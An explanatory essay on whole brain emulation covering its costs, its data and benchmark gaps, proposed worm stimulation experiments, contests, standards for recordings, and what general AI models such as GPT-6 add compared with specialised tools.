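Testing could also take longer than the table allows. The memo's author acknowledges that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to check. Testing whether an emulated mouse forgets a maze at the same rate as a living one over six months requires observing the living mouse for six months, however fast the computer is. Two to four months of testing would be enough to catch an emulation that failed at once, but perhaps not one whose memory or personality slowly drifted.

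These estimates in months also leave out the cost of running the emulation. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the memo's middle estimate of $40,000 an hour, running it continuously for a year would cost about $350 million.

The memo also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before general AI arrives would bring a human emulation forward by only about a week, because a capable AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. The author calls this calculation very stylised, and it rests largely on guesses about how much of that work would survive. By the same logic, the value of a narrow tracing tool depends on when general AI arrives. The tool could save billions of dollars on the first mouse connectome if general AI takes decades or governments hold it back, but if general AI is only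 a few years away, the tool replaces work that would soon have been almost free anyway.

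## Building the missing data and tests, and whether the tools must be narrow

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, and the first CASP contest came 23 years later. Someone who takes AlphaFold as a model for emulation can therefore argue that brain research lacks an archive and a blind test only because nobody has finished building them.

People have tried, though. In 1993, the United States launched a programme to integrate neuroscience data, on the premise that the job was too big for individual laboratories. A former director of the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility (INCF), which promotes shared data standards, recounts this history in a 2026 essay in The Transmitter and still sees no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for the brain. But the Protein Data Bank took 47 years to reach the size AlphaFold needed, so thirty years without success doesn't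 show that the job is impossible.

### Small animals first

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would record activity, test perturbations, map the wiring and label the molecules in the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. A modeller could then build an emulation with and without neuropeptides, for example, and check whether leaving them out worsened its predictions. Such comparisons would show which measurements are worth paying for in a mouse, where each costs far more.

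*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost "in the low $100Ms", and suggests that it could happen within the decade. That cost is roughly 1% of the cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank.

The money would buy far fewer examples, however. The same summary lists a project to record and scan 5 to 20 insects among those costing $10 million or more, which comes to at least $500,000 per insect. At that price, recording and scanning one insect for each of the 140,000 structures in the archive when AlphaFold was trained would cost $70 billion, which is too much for whole brains to serve as training examples the way whole proteins did.

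Single neurons might work better. Twenty flies have about 2.8 million neurons in total, and a program could learn to predict from a neuron's shape and molecules how it responds to its inputs. But fly neurons fall into several thousand types, and neurons of one type are very similar, so the number of distinct examples is probably closer to thousands than to millions.

Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that university laboratories can do all this work alone. They recommend startups and focused research organisations, which are teams set up for one large, engineering-heavy project. Many groups study the worm, for example, but their data is scattered across different formats, and no laboratory has all the skills that an emulation needs. Stephen Larson, who led the OpenWorm project for many years, called in 2021 for an institute to bring the specialists together. When Zanichelli and colleagues published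 their survey in 2025, the worm still had no focused research organisation.

### Models built ahead of the data

OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm from published results. It had a wiring map and a good physical model of how worms swim. But biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers estimated many values from other species. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) praises the attempt but concludes that "data was the limiting factor all along".

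The best-known warning comes from projects on much larger brains. Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics of emulation often point to the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013, took on related goals and ended in 2023 without emulating a brain of any size.

The modellers had some data. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes how Henry Markram's laboratory, which led Blue Brain, measured the electrical properties of many types of cortical neuron and built a model of each. The former INCF director worked on both projects and recalls years of negotiating shared protocols and definitions. But a list of neuron types doesn't show which neurons connect, so detailed models of rodent cortex have used algorithms to infer much of the wiring. Without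 a complete wiring map, or recordings from the same tissue, nobody could tell whether a simulation of that size was right.

Early models can still be useful if they are easy to run. The fly model with one adjustable number needed little computing power, and its failures pointed to neuropeptides and background activity as things to measure next. A supercomputer simulation would use far more computing power to reveal the same gaps.

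### Stimulating every neuron in the worm

Haspel and colleagues want to run the experiments that OpenWorm lacked. An engineer can simulate a computer chip by knowing how each transistor responds to its inputs and how the transistors connect. They want the same knowledge of every neuron in the worm, in the form of a function

yᵢ = fᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, s)

where yᵢ is the activity of neuron i, the x's are the recent activity of the cells that influence it, and s is the state of the animal. To find these functions, they suggest the following procedure:

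1. Engineer worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light. A worm has 302 neurons, so about two respond in an average worm. In 10 to 15% of worms none do, and these serve as controls.

2. Use fluid-filled channels to line up ten paralysed worms under a microscope.

3. Flash a light on all of them and record the calcium signal in every neuron about ten times a second.

4. Identify each neuron from a colour code built into the worms, so that results from different animals can go into one dataset.

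The experiment doesn't require aiming a laser at single neurons, so it is much easier to repeat. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup could test about 50,000 worms a year, compared with the 113 used for the existing atlas of signals in the worm's head. They consider that rate enough to measure the effects of all of the roughly 90,000 pairwise stimulations.

In a year, one setup would measure the effects of single neurons well and those of pairs poorly, and it would not test most groups of three. By a rough calculation, light would activate any given neuron in 50,000 / 150 ≈ 333 worms, two given neurons together in 50,000 / 150² ≈ 2 worms, and three together in 50,000 / 150³ ≈ 0.015. Ten setups would raise the figure for pairs to about 22 worms but would still miss most groups of three.

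A trained network could try to predict the missing combinations. Organisers could withhold the results for some of the pairs and run a blind contest to predict them, with simple addition as the baseline, as in the tests on pairs of genes.

The experiment would also supply more data for forecasting. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study by Simeon and others that trained networks on recordings from 284 worms. In the networks that improved most with more data, each doubling divided the error by about 1.57. Extending accurate forecasts from about 20 time steps to 180, or roughly two minutes, would take an estimated 8,400 worms, though extrapolating that far from 284 could easily fail. One of the proposed setups would record 8,400 worms in two months.

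Even if everything worked, the resulting model couldn't learn, because Haspel and colleagues restrict their first goal to behaviours that fit into recordings a few minutes long, such as crawling, feeding and laying eggs. Individual worms also differ. Although their neurons match, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Haspel and colleagues plan to measure this variation, build perhaps a thousand slightly different simulated worms, and check whether their responses to stimulation span the same range as those of a group of real worms. They haven't published a budget.

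### Agreeing on a test

Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to agree on evaluation criteria that go beyond predicting neural activity. The criteria would test whether an emulation behaves correctly in a body and responds correctly when someone silences or excites its neurons.

Even the basic definitions are still unsettled. On the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) raise the threshold for a "whole brain" from 90% of the neurons to 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. Their list of minimum requirements for an emulation leaves out plasticity, which Schons considers essential. Judges can't score the entries in a contest until somebody settles questions like these.

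Renaissance Philanthropy makes the general case for contests in which everyone works on the same task with the same public data. One of its examples is the Vesuvius Challenge, which offered more than $1 million in 2023 for reading a Roman scroll that a volcano had turned to charcoal. The scroll had been unreadable since its discovery in the 18th century. The organisers published X-ray scans of it, and three contestants trained neural networks that found over 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of the text. The contestants needed those scans, and an emulation contest would first have to pay for equivalent data.

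Shared datasets are hard to fund because they benefit a whole field more than the team that builds them. Renaissance Philanthropy adds that scientists tend to plan around the grants they expect, often $500,000 to $1 million, and don't spend time designing a dataset that would cost a hundred times as much. Its adviser Mike Frumkin considers the ability to produce new data more valuable than any fixed dataset, because researchers may not pick the right measure of success the first time. The virtual cell contests support this, since contestants exploited the first set of scores and the organisers had to change them. Contests can also narrow a field to whatever the leaderboard rewards, and the people who collect the data may get less credit than the winners.

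An ongoing public competition on brain datasets would be fairly cheap. The survey's summary lists a "Kaggle for Brain Emulation", named after the website that hosts machine-learning contests, in its $1 million category.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes whole brain emulation, is building a contest that uses artificial brains. According to the foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the organisers generate the brains, simulate the kind of data a laboratory would collect, and ask contestants to work out how each brain functions. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can show contestants exactly where a method went wrong. But a method that succeeds on an artificial brain designed without neuropeptides could still fail on a real worm.

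Carboncopies argues that validating models has replaced data collection as the main bottleneck, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still data. Carboncopies points out that fly researchers have a connectome but no validated model of the whole brain. Validating one would also require data, from recordings and perturbation experiments, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

Carboncopies also joins the Brain Preservation Foundation in supporting a $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. A winning entry would be strong evidence that a dead brain's wiring contains the information needed to emulate that individual. In 2025 the organisers awarded $25,000 for each of four papers that made progress towards this goal, but participants at the event were still asking what should count as "non-trivial".

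### Recordings that fit together

An archive is useful only if its entries are comparable. The former INCF director distinguishes three kinds of standardisation. The first is shared file formats, on which neuroscientists have made good progress. The second is shared experimental protocols, which cover details such as temperature and calibration and are rare outside a few large consortia. The third is a record of what each measurement means and how it was obtained, which almost never accompanies the published data.

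Measuring a neuron's voltage shows how much such details matter. A researcher presses a fluid-filled glass pipette against the cell, and an extra voltage arises where the fluid in the pipette meets the fluid around the cell. Unless the researcher corrects for it, the reading is off by 10 to 15 millivolts. Only some laboratories make this correction, and many papers don't mention it.

In the whole-brain fly model, neurons rest at −52 millivolts and spike at −45, a gap of 7 millivolts. The error can be about twice that. Suppose an uncorrected reading puts the resting voltage at −40. If a modeller combined it with another laboratory's corrected threshold of −45, the simulated neuron would rest above its threshold and never stop firing.

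About a decade ago, Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues estimated how differences in method had affected thousands of published measurements. Correcting for these effects raised the accuracy of matching new recordings to known neuron types from 48% to 81%. Much of the apparent biological variety therefore came from differences in method. Encouragingly, the team recovered a good deal of the missing information years after the experiments.

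Some researchers expect large models to deal with such differences by themselves, much as language models learned from web pages that nobody had standardised. In 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* extends his argument to brain data and proposes training large models on recordings from many species, tasks and instruments.

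The former INCF director accepts part of this. A network can correct for differences between laboratories if it has a description of each laboratory's methods, if the datasets overlap, and if the biological differences don't coincide with the differences in method. A simple model shows why the overlap matters:

reading = voltage of the cell type + offset of the laboratory

Suppose one laboratory records only cells of type A and gets an average of −70 millivolts, while another records only type B and gets −58. The 12-millivolt difference could come from the cells, the laboratories or both. A million more recordings of the same kind would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A few recordings planned to separate the effects of cell type and laboratory can be more useful. If the second laboratory also records a few cells of type A and gets −58 for those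 too, the laboratories' methods explain the whole difference.

Results from brain models so far don't clearly favour either side. Pretraining on two kinds of recording worked better than pretraining on one, but adding recordings from other zebrafish barely helped the ZAPBench video model. The former INCF director has a stake in the argument, having founded a company that developed a data standard. The two camps want many of the same things. Advocates of large models also call for shared archives, common standards and professional engineers, and complain that too much data stays on the hard drives of the laboratories that collected it.

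### A general model designs proteins

AlphaFold succeeded as a specialised program, but general models have improved a lot since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though that figure comes from a separate experiment. Success also varied between targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6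 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to a single target, and only one bound to the hardest.

The general models did better at modifying proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, 70% of the 182 new versions bound to the target.

Computer tests suggest that general models are overtaking specialised ones on some tasks. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a fixed structural feature, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. OpenAI cautions that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. The models are also still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its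 sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

Protein design is a favourable case for a general model because decades of measurements are already public. The specialised programs that filled the gaps in the first experiment also learned from solved protein structures. The results therefore show that a general model can make good use of existing data, but that ability is of little help in a field that lacks the data.

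### What reasoning can add to missing measurements

A general model can't deduce a measurement from data that doesn't contain it. Take the two neurons whose recorded activity fits either a strong connection with a high threshold or a weak connection with a low one. Call these explanations H₁ and H₂, and the recording D. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

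Both explanations predict the recording equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and no analysis of the recording can change the odds between them.

A general model could help with the last ratio, which reflects background knowledge. A model trained on thousands of papers might capture the pattern that neurons of this type rarely have high thresholds. That would improve a guess about a typical neuron, but it would reveal much less about a synapse whose strength depends on what one particular animal has learned.

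A general model could also choose the experiment that would settle the question, in this case stimulating the first neuron, but somebody would still have to do it. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has advanced biology more slowly than mathematics or physics because biology depends on real experiments.

Other useful work needs no new tissue. A general model could read old papers and record which laboratories corrected their voltages, much as Tripathy's team did with older methods. The survey's summary lists mining the literature with AI among the projects that would cost about $100,000. A general model can also write specialised programs, and one wrote the program that made the best short-context forecasts on ZAPBench.

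Emulation does not require every tool to be narrow. Small specialised networks suit proofreading, where labelled examples are plentiful. But choosing experiments and reconciling the records of a hundred laboratories have no fixed input and output, so nobody can train a program like AlphaFold to do these tasks.

A tracing network stays narrow even if a general model wrote its code, so it would still suit people who want emulation to arrive before general AI. But if laboratories come to rely on each new general model to plan their experiments, emulation won't arrive first.
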